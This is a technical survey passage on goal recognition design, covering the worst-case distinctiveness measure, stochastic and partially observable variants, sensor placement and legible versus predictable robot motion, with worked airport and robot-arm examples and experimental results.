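The same search can also find changes that hide the agent's goal from the observer. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* defines a privacy measure that is high when no shortest plan reveals its goal early. In the airport, removing four moves raises this measure from 0 to 4. One way is to block the last step ahead in the two columns on each side of the hall. The only shortest walk to either gate then goes straight up the middle, so even a passenger who isn't trying to hide her gate doesn't reveal it for four steps. The wcd does not reflect this change because it is 4 both before and after.

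The same paper also includes measures unrelated to recognition. An airport operator might want passengers to pass close to the shops, and an emergency planner might want to keep evacuees away from a volcano. In the example hall, a passenger bound for one gate is on average 5 squares from the other gate, and removing two moves lowers this to 3.86. Distance measures like this one were easier to improve, with success in 27.5% of problems.

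### A network that predicts the wcd

Most of the methods above recompute the wcd for every layout they consider and assume that actors follow optimal plans or stay within a fixed margin of optimal. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to overcome both limits in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, which also appeared as *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*.

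One method starts with a model of how the agent behaves, which can be a formula or a neural network trained on human choices. It then generates 150,000 random grids, computes the wcd of each for that agent, and trains a separate neural network to predict the wcd from the layout. For optimal agents on 13-by-13 grids, the mean squared error was about 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 steps.

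To choose changes, they minimise

$$L = wcd(w', h) + \sum_i \lambda_i \bigl(c_i(w, w') - B_i\bigr)$$

where w is the original layout, w′ is the changed layout and h is the model of the agent. For each type of change i, $c_i$ is the amount of change and $B_i$ is the budget. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ works as a price, so raising it leads to fewer changes. The network makes it possible to compute a gradient, which estimates how much changing each square would lower L. The method makes the single change with the largest estimated benefit, or the next largest if that change is impossible, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Because the budget is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. Kasumba and colleagues therefore run the method with several prices and record how many changes each run makes.

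This formulation allows changes that pruned-reduce cannot handle, such as unblocking squares. It also drops the original constraint that the lowest cost of reaching each goal must stay the same, so a design may make the actor's route longer.

On 6-by-6 grids with optimal agents, the method lowered the wcd about as much as exhaustive search did. With the largest budget, it took 0.2 seconds, while exhaustive search took about 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, neither exhaustive search nor pruned-reduce finished any problem within an hour. There the method lowered the wcd more than greedy searches, which make the single most helpful change at each step. It also did well with simulated agents that overvalue immediate rewards, and in a cooking game where the goals are recipes and the designer moves ingredients and equipment around the kitchen. The reported running times exclude preparation, and a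 designer has to train a new network for each grid size and each model of the agent.

### Two studies with people

Kasumba and colleagues then tested the method with people, which they believe no earlier study of environment design for goal recognition had done. In the first experiment, 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 15 games, moving from a start to a goal on random 6-by-6 grids. A network trained on the moves of 160 of them predicted the next move of 20 other workers with an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for a model that assumes people follow a shortest path.

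Kasumba and colleagues conclude that people deviate significantly from optimal behaviour, but some of the gap may come from their optimal model. It picks one of the shortest paths, so a worker who took a different path of the same length could count as an error. In the airport, a model like this would often be wrong about passengers who take a shortest route. But the workers also seem to have taken longer routes than necessary. The training data contain about 70,000 moves from 2,400 games, or about 29 moves per game, far more than most shortest routes on a 6-by-6 grid would need.

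In the second experiment, 200 workers played on 30 grids, and each worker saw one of four versions. The first group saw the original grids. The second saw grids changed by greedy search with the learned model of behaviour. The third and fourth saw grids changed by the gradient method, which used the learned model for the third group and assumed shortest paths for the fourth. The methods could make as many as 20 changes to each 36-square grid.

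Kasumba and colleagues counted how many actions overlapped between workers who had different goals on the same grid. The gradient method with the learned model generally produced the least overlap. The researchers also gave the first part of each worker's moves to a program that inferred the goal with Bayes' rule, and the program was most accurate on the grids designed by this method. The overlap count is the stronger evidence, because the program calculated its likelihoods with the learned model of behaviour, which may have favoured grids designed with that model.

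The workers saw only their own goal, and the other appeared as a blocked square. They therefore could not know which two goals the program was meant to distinguish, so they could neither help nor mislead it.

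## Random action outcomes and observers with partial sight

In the airport hall, every move takes the passenger where she meant to go, but on a wet floor she might slip. Suppose the barrier stands in front of the entrance, so every passenger starts with a sideways step, and one sideways step in five slides the wrong way. An officer who initially considers both gates equally likely and sees a passenger land on the right can't rule out the left gate. The probability that the passenger is heading for the right gate rises to 0.8, rather than to 1 as it would on a dry floor.

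*Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, 2021) points out that an observer in the physical world usually sees where an agent ends up, not what it was trying to do. The observer can work out the action from the change of position if outcomes are certain, but if they are random, the agent may have turned deliberately or because its wheels slipped.

Research on the problem began with an easier case, in which the observer sees both the attempted action and its result. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, 2016) models the actor's choices as an MDP. Its example is a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, leaving it where it was. A slip cannot mislead an observer who sees what the robot attempted, but chance still affects how long the goal stays hidden.

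### Expected cost instead of a longest path

A robot that can fail to move could in principle keep failing, so the longest ambiguous run has no upper limit. Wayllace and colleagues therefore redefine wcd as an expected cost. In place of the shared beginning of two plans they use a policy prefix, which gives an action for the starting state and for some of the states the actor can reach from it. A prefix is non-distinctive if it agrees, in all those states, with an optimal policy for one goal and an optimal policy for another. It ends at boundary states, which the actor can reach by following the prefix but for which the prefix gives no action. The expected cost of following a prefix π from state s to the boundary is

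$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\,\bigl[C(s, \pi(s), s') + V_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

where T is the probability of moving from s to s′, C is the cost of the move, and $V_\pi$ is 0 at the boundary. The wcd is the highest value of $V_\pi$ at the start for any non-distinctive prefix.

If each move in the airport fails 10% of the time and leaves the passenger where she was, a step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average. With four ambiguous steps, the wcd rises from 4 to 4/0.9, or about 4.44.

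This number is a weaker guarantee for the officer than the original one. On a dry floor, no passenger can take more than four ambiguous steps. On the wet floor, about 8% of passengers who walk straight ahead need more than five attempts to reach the far wall, and there is no upper limit on how many attempts a passenger might need.

### Why comparing pairs of goals fails

The 2016 definition still compared goals in pairs. The three-goal example that Wayllace and colleagues published in 2017 shows why this can give an answer that is too low.

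There are three goals, A, B and C. The actor has only one possible first move, which takes it to junction 1 or junction 2 with equal probability. The outcomes of all later moves are certain. From junction 1, an actor bound for A goes straight there, while one bound for B or C continues to junction 2. From junction 2, an actor bound for B goes straight there, while one bound for A or C continues to junction 3, where the routes to A and C separate. Every move costs 1.

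The actor can always make two moves without revealing its goal. If it goes through junction 1 to junction 2, the goal may be B or C. If it lands at junction 2 and continues to junction 3, the goal may be A or C. The wcd should therefore be 2, but no pair of goals gives that answer:

| Goals considered | Ambiguous moves if junction 1 comes first | Ambiguous moves if junction 2 comes first | Expected cost |
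|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A calculation that fixes the pair in advance therefore misses half of the ambiguity in the second move.

### Keeping track of the remaining goals

The corrected measure, all-goals wcd, considers every goal at once, which requires more information than the actor's position. An actor at junction 3 may be heading for A or C if it landed at junction 2, but it must be heading for C if it came through junction 1, because an actor bound for A would have gone there directly.

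Wayllace and colleagues handle this with an augmented MDP, in which each state is a pair (s, G′) of a position and the set of goals still possible. Let $G_a$ be the set of goals for which action a is optimal in s. After the actor takes a, only the goals in both G′ and $G_a$ remain. The all-goals wcd is the value at the start, with every goal still possible, of

$$V(s, G') = \max_{a}\ \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[C(s,a,s') + V(s',\, G' \cap G_a)\bigr]$$

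where the maximum covers only actions that leave at least two goals. If no such action exists, V is 0. An actor planning its route solves a similar equation, the Bellman equation, with a minimum, because it wants the lowest cost. The designer needs a maximum to find the worst case.

In the example, V is 0 at junction 2 when goals B and C remain possible, and at junction 3 when A and C remain possible, because the next action reveals the goal in both cases. V is therefore 1 at junctions 1 and 2 when all three goals are possible. At the start, V is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

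The calculation cannot go around a loop forever, which is otherwise a risk when maximising a cost. A loop would have to leave the set of possible goals unchanged, so every action in it would be optimal for the same goal, and an optimal actor never circles without reaching its goal.

The all-goals wcd is never lower than the pairwise value, and the two are equal when there are only two goals. Computing the all-goals wcd is P-complete in the number of augmented states the actor can reach, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. The number of states can be large because each position can be paired with any subset of the goals. A hall of 25 squares with ten goals has up to 25,600 augmented states, although the actor can usually reach only some of them.

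### Expected-case distinctiveness

Expected-case distinctiveness (ecd) replaces this maximum with a weighted average:

$$E(s, G') = \sum_{a} P(a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[C(s,a,s') + E(s',\, G' \cap G_a)\bigr], \qquad P(a) \propto \sum_{g \in G_a} w_g$$

Here $w_g$ is the prior probability of goal g, so an action gets more weight if it suits more goals or more likely ones. As before, costs stop counting once fewer than two goals remain. The ecd never exceeds the all-goals wcd, and it is easier to compute because it doesn't require searching for the worst policy.

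The two measures can rank designs differently. Suppose a hall has two gates on the left and two on the right. The routes to the left gates share their first six steps, and the routes to the right gates share their first four. A passenger's first step shows which side they are heading for, and 90% go right. The wcd is 6 and the ecd is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. One design cuts the shared steps on the left from six to three, which lowers the wcd to 4 and the ecd to 3.9. Another cuts the shared steps on the right from four to one, which leaves the wcd at 6 but lowers the ecd to 1.5. A designer who cares about the typical passenger would choose the second design.

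The criticism that wcd leaves out what the observer already knows also applies in part to ecd. The priors affect how much each ambiguous route counts, but ecd does not measure how confident the observer is along the way. In the airport with two gates, a step ahead is consistent with both, so its weight is their combined prior of 1. The two sideways steps also have a combined weight of 1, however the prior is divided. The ecd is therefore the same whether half of the passengers fly domestically or 99 in 100 do, although in the second case the officer is almost certain of a passenger's gate before the passenger moves.

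### Tests with random outcomes

Wayllace and colleagues tested the measures on 22 problems from five domains, including slippery grids, block stacking with a 25% chance of dropping the block, and deliveries by trucks that sometimes reach the wrong city. Removing one action lowered the all-goals wcd in 5 problems and the ecd in 8. Removing two lowered the wcd in 8 and the ecd in 9. In one block-stacking problem, the wcd stayed at 14.6 whichever one or two actions they removed, while the ecd fell from 10.2 to 8.3 with one removal and to 7.9 with two. They weighted all goals equally, so the tests measure the effect of averaging over routes but not the value of knowing the priors.

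In three of the domains no removal helped, because each goal had only one or two optimal policies.

Correcting the definition changed the values little. Among the problems the older method finished, the two methods gave different values in four. The largest difference was in a delivery problem, where the older method gave 7.3 and the new one gave 8.1. The new method was much faster because it solves a single problem, while the older one goes through every shared policy for every pair of goals. For a 32-by-32 room with three goals, the search for one action to remove took 140 seconds instead of more than ten hours.

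### Unseen actions, coarse sensors and noisy sensors

Partial sight can hide an agent's goal from an observer even when every action has a certain outcome. Keren and colleagues (2019) describe the observer's sight with a sensor model, which lists the signals each action may produce. An unseen action produces no signal, so the observer cannot tell it from standing still. A coarse sensor gives the same signal for several actions, while a noisy sensor may give any of several signals for the same action. A path is non-distinctive if at least one sequence of signals it could produce also fits a legal plan for another goal.

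In their version of the airport, some squares have no sensor, including the one to the right of the entrance and the one to the right of the aisle's far end. A passenger bound for the right gate can walk four squares ahead and then step right unseen. Only her sixth step, onto the gate, reveals her goal, so the wcd rises from 4 to 5. A passenger bound for the left gate still reveals hers on the fifth step.

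The wcd is also 5 if the remaining sensors are coarse and report only which zone of the hall a passenger has entered, but more routes are now ambiguous. A passenger who steps right at the entrance and then goes ahead produces the same signal as one who walks straight up the middle, and she may almost reach her gate before the officer can identify it. With noisy sensors, that second step may register in either of two zones, one of which would reveal her gate. The wcd is still 5 because it is calculated using the least informative signal every time, so a noisy sensor that usually works does not lower it.

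In this hall, the barrier alone leaves a wcd of 1, and adding a sensor to the right of the entrance reduces it to 0. Without the sensor, an officer who had a clock and knew that passengers never pause could still infer a passenger's goal from the lack of observations after an unseen turn. The model doesn't allow this inference because it assumes that an actor may wait for any length of time.

Unseen actions can raise the wcd far more than this. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) describes a truck that serves three depots. For one goal, it must deliver parcel 1 to the second depot and parcels 2 and 3 to the third. For the other, it must take parcel 1 to the third depot and bring parcel 3 from the second depot back to the first. If the observer sees every action, the wcd is 1, because only the loading of parcel 1 fits both goals. If a roof hides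 all loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck driving from the first depot to the second and then the third, which it does for either goal. The truck can then complete the eight-step plan for the first goal without revealing it, so the wcd is 8. A single sensor on parcel 2 brings the wcd back to 1, because the truck reveals its goal either by triggering the sensor or by leaving without triggering it.

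The effect of hiding actions therefore depends on which actions are hidden as well as how many. When Keren and colleagues hid a random 20% of actions, the average wcd rose from 10.36 to 11.1 in grid navigation and from 2.06 to 2.82 in block-words. When they hid all loading and unloading in a set of delivery problems, the average rose from 3.77 to 4.87.

The 2019 tests used other problems and found larger effects in grid navigation. The average wcd was 10.1 with full view, 13.9 with some actions unseen, 14.9 when the other sensors were also coarse, and 15.9 when they were noisy as well. With full view, letting actors waste up to three steps raised the average only to 12.1.

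To compute these values, Keren and colleagues adapted the planning problem with two imaginary passengers. The passengers now earn the discount when they produce the same signals, even if their steps differ, and one of them also earns it for moves that nobody sees. Because only one passenger earns the discount for unseen moves, the planner has to solve the problem twice for each pair of goals, once with each passenger in that role. In the airport example, the values are 4 for the left gate and 5 for the right.

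### Improving the sensors

Sensor placement makes an unseen action visible. Sensor refinement makes an action distinguishable from others that used to produce the same signal. Neither affects the actor's routes or costs, so a designer can use them where blocking a route would force someone into a detour. (An actor that wants its goal known can also choose a route to suit the observer's sensors, an approach covered with legible policies.)

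Keren and colleagues prove that better sensors never raise the wcd. Sensors alone therefore can never lower it below its value in full view, which is what perfect sensors would achieve. In the 2016 results for grid navigation with 10% of actions hidden, adding up to four sensors lowered the average wcd from 10.46 to 10.36, the same as the average in full view. Allowing four changes, each either an added sensor or a removed action, lowered it to 9.34.

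When choosing where to put sensors, Keren and colleagues consider only the unseen actions on the longest ambiguous path, for the same reason that the search for barriers is limited to the worst pair of plans.

Sensors helped in some domains where removing actions never did. When some actions were unseen, placing up to four sensors lowered the wcd in 71% of intrusion-detection problems and 17% of spaceship maintenance problems. In grid navigation, placing sensors helped in 84% of problems and removing actions in 67%. The gap was wider with coarse sensors, where refining the sensors helped in 67% of problems and removing actions in 22%. These figures depend partly on the set-up, because the researchers hid or blurred actions at random and some of the improvement came from undoing this.

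### Random outcomes and poor sight together

*Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, 2020) combines random action outcomes with partial sight. The observer sees only the actor's state, never its actions. Some states look alike, so the observer notices a move only when the new state looks different from the old one.

Their worked example has the same structure as a small hall with two aisles. A passenger tries to enter the aisle on the same side as her gate, but she ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time if she wants the left gate and 20% of the time if she wants the right gate. She then has to cross over before she can continue. The officer's sensor detects that she is in an aisle but not which one, so her goal becomes clear only when she reaches her gate. A passenger going to the right gate takes 2.2 actions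 on average, which is the expected wcd.

A sensor that distinguishes the aisles lowers the value to 2. Seeing a passenger in the left aisle still doesn't reveal her goal, because she may be there by mistake. Her second action reveals it, because she either continues to the left gate or crosses over. If the officer could also see which aisle she had aimed for, her first action would reveal her goal. Better position sensors therefore cannot remove all the ambiguity caused by random outcomes.

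Both published values include the action that reveals the goal, which earlier definitions leave out. Without it they would be 1.2 and 1.

The augmented MDP needs a new rule for eliminating goals. Wayllace and colleagues keep a goal as possible after a move if the signal has not changed, if the action is optimal for that goal, or if an action optimal for that goal, taken from another state that looks the same, could have produced the same change of signal. Because the observer can't see a passenger cross between the aisles, the calculation could also include a passenger who crosses back and forth forever. No optimal passenger would do this, because each crossing serves a different gate. The method avoids this problem by first building the augmented MDP for an observer with full sight, which separates the routes to the two goals, and then adding the sensors.

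In tests on 40 problems, one change to the sensors or the available actions lowered the expected wcd in 83% of cases, and two changes did so in 97%. With three changes, only 64% of the problems finished within two days, but the expected wcd fell in all of those. Refining sensors helped in 79% of cases and removing actions in 57%. The largest reductions were from 79 to 38 with sensor refinement and from 79 to 48 with action removal. Here too the researchers had made the sensors poor at the start, for example by merging up to four neighbouring squares into one signal, so refining them could help a lot.

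### Actors who make mistakes

All of these stochastic methods assume the actor follows an optimal policy. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) allows policies with up to u suboptimal actions. It also counts costs to the observer instead of the actor, since an officer waiting to identify a passenger's goal cares about the number of actions, not the passenger's effort.

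Even one mistake breaks the earlier method. Suppose a random first move takes the actor to one of two places. One legal policy crosses from the first place to the second, and another crosses in the opposite direction. No legal policy includes both crossings, because the actor would never reach its goal. But each crossing is compatible with both goals, so a calculation that records only which goals remain possible can combine the crossings into an endless loop and return an infinite wcd.

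Wayllace and Yeoh therefore record which policies remain possible, as well as which goals. This removes the loop, but the maximum may still combine one policy after one random outcome with a different policy after another, in a way that no actor would. They therefore have to evaluate the ambiguous part of each legal policy separately, although they can group policies that share the same ambiguous part.

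Allowing for the actor's mistakes can change the design. In an example from Wayllace's thesis, the actor can wander between two states that look the same to the observer. Removing the two actions that allow this lowers the wcd from 1.5 to 1.1. A designer who assumed optimal actors would leave both actions in place, because no optimal policy uses them.

Wayllace and Yeoh ran the method on 39 problems. When actors could make one mistake and the observer had a full view, removing one action lowered the wcd in 20 problems, and removing up to three lowered it in 23. With two mistakes allowed, the numbers were 16 and 19. When the observer had partial sight and actors could make one mistake, refining a single state helped in 18 problems, and in 12 of those it helped as much as refining every state.

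The calculation's running time limits its use. The problems had between 12 and 527,866 legal policies, and in the room domain, where an action can have up to six outcomes, the calculation finished within 52 hours only on the smallest problem. Wayllace and Yeoh conclude that an exact method must list the policies. They suggest looking for a different measure that depends only on where the actor is now in relation to the start and the possible goals, not on how it got there.

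## Legible and predictable motion

In legible planning, the actor itself makes its goal clear. A robot porter in the airport can do this without lengthening its route by turning at the entrance. A robot arm reaching across a table can move in any direction and usually has only one shortest path to each object, so it has to take a longer path to reveal its goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from two inferences that run in opposite directions. An observer who sees someone pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that she wants coffee. This is an inference from action to goal, and legible motion makes it quick and confident. An observer who already knows that she wants coffee expects her to grind some beans. This is an inference from goal to action, and predictable motion matches the expectation it produces.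 (In task planning, "predictability" often means how easily an observer can guess the rest of a plan, a notion that a later section compares with this one.)

Motion that people expect is not always clear to them, although many roboticists had assumed it would be. Dragan and Srinivasa give handwriting as a counterexample. People scribble in their diaries, as anyone who knows them would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

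### From costs to probabilities

Both measures use a cost function C, which assigns a cost to a whole path, or trajectory, ξ. C represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, which may differ from what the motion really costs the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, added up over time. The cheapest trajectory is then a straight line at constant speed. The predictability score is

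$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi]).$$

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose a designer knows only the average cost that the observer expects. Of the many probability distributions over trajectories with that average, the one with the highest entropy adds no further assumptions, and it is proportional to exp(−λC). The multiplier λ plays the same role as β in Baker and colleagues' rule, and Dragan absorbs it into C.

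To infer the goal, the observer applies Bayes' rule. The likelihood of the movement so far, from the start S to the current position Q, is the probability that a trajectory from S to goal G would begin that way. Computing it exactly means adding up all the trajectories between two points, which takes too long for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which replaces the whole sum with the value for the cheapest trajectory, multiplied by a constant. This gives

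$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}\,P(G)$$

where $V_G(Q)$, the cost-to-go, is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q. The numerator depends on the cost of reaching G by way of the observed movement, and the denominator on the cost of going there directly. The bigger the detour, the less probable the goal. If C is quadratic, the constant is the same for every goal and cancels. For other cost functions the formula is a rougher approximation.

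Let p(t) be the probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal, G*, after watching the movement up to time t. The legibility score is a weighted average of p(t) over the whole movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^T f(t)\,p(t)\,dt, \qquad K = \int_0^T f(t)\,dt$$

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the total duration, so early moments count most. A score of 1 would require the observer to be certain of the goal from the start, which is impossible when more than one goal is plausible. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) therefore advise in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that these scores be interpreted only relative to each other.

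### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), with one goal on the left at (−3, 4) and another on the right at (3, 4). The cost of a path is its length, and each goal is 5 units away. The observer considers both goals equally likely. The robot is heading for the goal on the right.

If it moves one unit straight towards that goal, it reaches (0.6, 0.8). The right goal is now 4 units away and the left one is 4.82 units away. The odds in favour of the right goal are $e^{4.82-4}$ to 1, so its probability is about 0.69.

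If the robot instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the right goal and 5.66 from the left. The probability of the right goal is about 0.77, although the robot has made less progress towards it. The whole path is 5.47 units long instead of 5, so by the predictability score it is only 0.62 times as likely as the straight path.

The table extends the comparison to longer detours. In each case the robot moves sideways, turns, and heads straight for the right goal. The robot keeps a constant speed within each trip, and all four trips take the same time.

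| Distance moved sideways first | Total length | Predictability relative to the straight path | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 5.47 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 18.06 | 0.000002 | 0.93 |

The last row is absurd as robot behaviour, but it has the best legibility score.

### Why exaggeration appears

Dragan and Srinivasa search for legible trajectories with functional gradient ascent. The program stores the trajectory as a list of waypoints and begins with the most predictable one, here the straight line. At each iteration it calculates how moving each waypoint would change the score, then shifts the whole trajectory a little in the direction that raises it:

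$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta} M^{-1} \nabla \text{Legibility}$$

Here η sets the step size, and the matrix M spreads each change to the neighbouring waypoints so that the path stays smooth. At time t the gradient is proportional to

$$f(t)\,P(G^*)\sum_{G} P(G)\,\bigl(\nabla V_G - \nabla V_{G^*}\bigr)$$

with every probability and cost-to-go taken at the robot's position at that moment. The gradient pushes each waypoint towards the true goal and away from the others. Goals that are still plausible have the most influence.

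In the worked example, moving forward brings the robot closer to both goals, so it does little to show which one the robot is heading for. Moving right brings it closer to one goal and further from the other. With the squared-speed cost, the forward parts cancel exactly and the gradient points directly to the right. The robot therefore swings wide of the straight line, much as an animator exaggerates a character's movement to make it clear. This behaviour follows from maximising the score, not from a rule that Dragan and Srinivasa programmed.

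The same calculation produces other forms of exaggeration. When Dragan applied it to a robot's hand, the robot opened its fingers less than necessary to show that it would grasp the smaller of two objects, and more than necessary for the larger. If C also penalises coming close to obstacles, the legible path can pass much nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this makes the goals easier to tell apart. The more weight f gives to the first moments, the earlier the exaggeration comes, and in the extreme case the robot signals at the very start.

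Gradient ascent may stop at a trajectory that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Dragan and Srinivasa show that different starting trajectories can lead to different results, and that starting with the most predictable one does not guarantee the best result.

### Exaggeration without limit

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and the squared-speed cost, the gradient is not zero at any finite distance, so the program can always raise the score by bending the path further. Yammanuru and colleagues had the same problem with a different optimiser, whose paths became more and more extreme between the 80th and 1,000th iterations.

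The formula for the goal's probability causes this. The cost of the path so far, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. If a robot has wandered ten units sideways, neither goal explains its path well, but the goal on the left explains it less well. Since the observer in the model has to choose one of the two, she becomes almost certain of the goal on the right.

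A real observer might decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else. In the worked example, suppose she adds "something else" to the list with a fixed weight of 0.01. Each goal has a weight of 1 while the robot is on a shortest path to it, and the weight falls by a factor of e for every unit of detour. After one unit sideways, the probability of the right goal is 0.76, nearly the same as without the added option. It peaks at about 0.90 after almost three units, falls to 0.80 after four, and is close to zero after ten. The distance already travelled no longer cancels out, because it lowers the weights of the two goals but not the weight of "something else".

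As a remedy, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, proposed a trust region, which is a limit on how unpredictable the trajectory may become:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{Legibility}(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le C_{\max}$$

While the cost is below the limit, the program takes the same steps as before. Once the cost reaches the limit, the program removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and corrects any small overshoot. The robot can still change the shape of its path, for example by exaggerating earlier and straightening out later. In the worked example, a limit of 5.47 allows the one-unit detour and excludes the two longer ones.

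Dragan explains the trust region as an indirect way to keep "something else" improbable. Limiting the cost of the whole trajectory also limits the cost of any part the observer has seen, and therefore how badly the listed goals can explain that part. In experiments with people, covered in the next section, exaggeration helped them infer the goal up to a point, but further exaggeration left them less sure of it.

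The limit keeps the robot away from trajectories where the observer model fails but, as Dragan acknowledges, does not correct the model. Someone also has to choose the limit, and no single value suits every problem. A limit of 5.47 allows a useful detour in the worked example but would rule out even the straight path to a goal six units away.

### When the two properties agree

If only one goal is plausible, the observer knows it before the robot moves. A detour can't make the goal any clearer, so the robot should take the predictable path.

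The two properties can also agree when there are several goals. If the goals in the worked example were at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), moving one unit straight towards the right-hand goal would raise its probability to 0.88, and no other one-unit move would raise it more. Yammanuru and colleagues also found that the straight line was the most legible path when the goals lay in opposite directions. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a scene with three goals in a row where the most legible path to the middle goal is also the predictable one, because bending either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

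The conflict is sharpest when the goals are close together. With goals at (−1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, 4.8), still 5 units from the start, moving one unit straight towards the right goal raises its probability to only 0.55. Short reaches create a similar problem. Halving every distance in the original example would lower the probability after the first fifth of the straight path from 0.69 to 0.60, because a detour to the other goal would be shorter.

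A robot could therefore check the scene first and exaggerate its motion only when necessary. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) defines a scene as ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the probability of the true goal exceeds that of some other goal by less than a chosen threshold. With equal priors, this difference is always zero at the start, so whether a scene counts as ambiguous depends on when the difference is measured. In practice, the paper uses a faster geometric test, which treats the scene as ambiguous if another goal lies inside an ellipse that extends from the robot to beyond its goal.

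In one study, a robot generates its motion with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. One small added network steers the model towards legible motion in ambiguous scenes, and another towards efficient motion elsewhere. The first network learned from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations, and the second from the most efficient fifth. In simulation, this made motion more legible in ambiguous scenes and kept it efficient in the rest. But the study measured legibility by how far the robot stayed from the wrong goal, especially early on, rather than by what observers inferred about its goal.

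Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let the user set legibility on a scale from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible. They describe 0 as the most predictable, but predictability and legibility are separate measures, and one scale cannot set both. They built the scale by ranking curves by legibility alone, so 0 only marks the middle of that ranking. The most efficient path may fall elsewhere, and when the goals are in opposite directions, it would rank at or near the top.

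### Knowing what the observer expects

All these calculations assume that the robot knows C. If it uses the wrong C, it will misjudge what surprises the observer and what she infers from the surprise. For instance, an observer who expects a robot arm to swing wide around nearby objects may see an exaggerated curve as an ordinary reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa regard finding C as a major open problem, partly because people disagree about how a complicated robot will move. When they asked five people how a two-armed robot would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. If an observer demonstrates the motion she expects, the robot can look for a cost function that explains her demonstrations. This works for robots with few moving parts, but Dragan found it intractable for arms with many joints. She also tried showing people examples to teach them the robot's C. This helped, but much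 less when the motion looked unnatural, and showing more examples did not eliminate the difference.

Another option is to learn the observer model from data. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose this in *SLOT-V*, objecting that earlier planners relied on hand-written observer models. Designers then no longer have to guess a formula, but the planner depends on how well the training data represent the people who will watch the robot.

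Even with the right C, the robot needs the cost-to-go from every point on its path to every candidate goal. For the squared-speed cost, a simple formula gives these values, and planning legible motion takes no longer than planning predictable motion. The values are hard to compute for a robot with many joints moving among obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that rough estimates may be good enough, since an error matters only if it changes which trajectory is most legible.

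### Knowing the possible goals

The robot also needs a list of the goals the observer is considering. The trust region reduces the harm from leaving out the possibility that the robot is doing something else entirely, but it doesn't help when a specific goal is missing from the list. Suppose the observer in the worked example also notices a cup at (6, 4), and the robot's list contains only the original two goals. The robot will bend its path to the right to rule out the left goal, which will make the cup look more likely.

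Adding every possible goal to the list solves this problem but makes it harder to move legibly. Dragan notes that as scenes become more crowded, optimising for legibility gains little over moving predictably, because a path that bends away from one goal soon bends towards another.

In some settings it isn't clear what should count as a goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines robots that meet people head-on in a hallway, and argues that a destination is hard to define in a crowded, changing space. Someone walking towards the robot mainly needs to know on which side it will pass. Yammanuru and colleagues describe an earlier planner by Bastarache and colleagues that treats passing on the left and passing on the right as the goals and replans at every step. The formulas still apply to these goals, which move with the person.

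A robot that helps someone steer a wheelchair or a mechanical arm may have no goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that such a robot should move in a way that shows which goal it has inferred for the user, and show its confidence by adjusting how much control it takes. The user can then notice a wrong guess and correct it.

### Seeing from one side

The original legibility score assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the robot is. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) instead models an observer who watches from a particular place. It projects the trajectory and the goals onto a flat image, as a camera would, and computes the cost of the projected trajectory, C(T(ξ)), where T is the projection. The rest of the method stays the same.

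Suppose the robot in the worked example is an arm above a table, and the observer sits to its left, looking along the row of goals from 9 degrees above the tabletop. The goals are 6 units apart, but ignoring perspective, she sees the right-hand one only 0.94 units higher than the left-hand one. The arm appears to rise by just 0.16 units when it moves one unit to the right, but by 0.99 when it moves one unit up. To indicate the right-hand goal to this observer, the arm should therefore exaggerate upwards. Nikolaidis and colleagues' program found this strategy without being instructed to use it. The resulting path was less legible by the original score, so a robot with observers on different sides may have to favour one of them.

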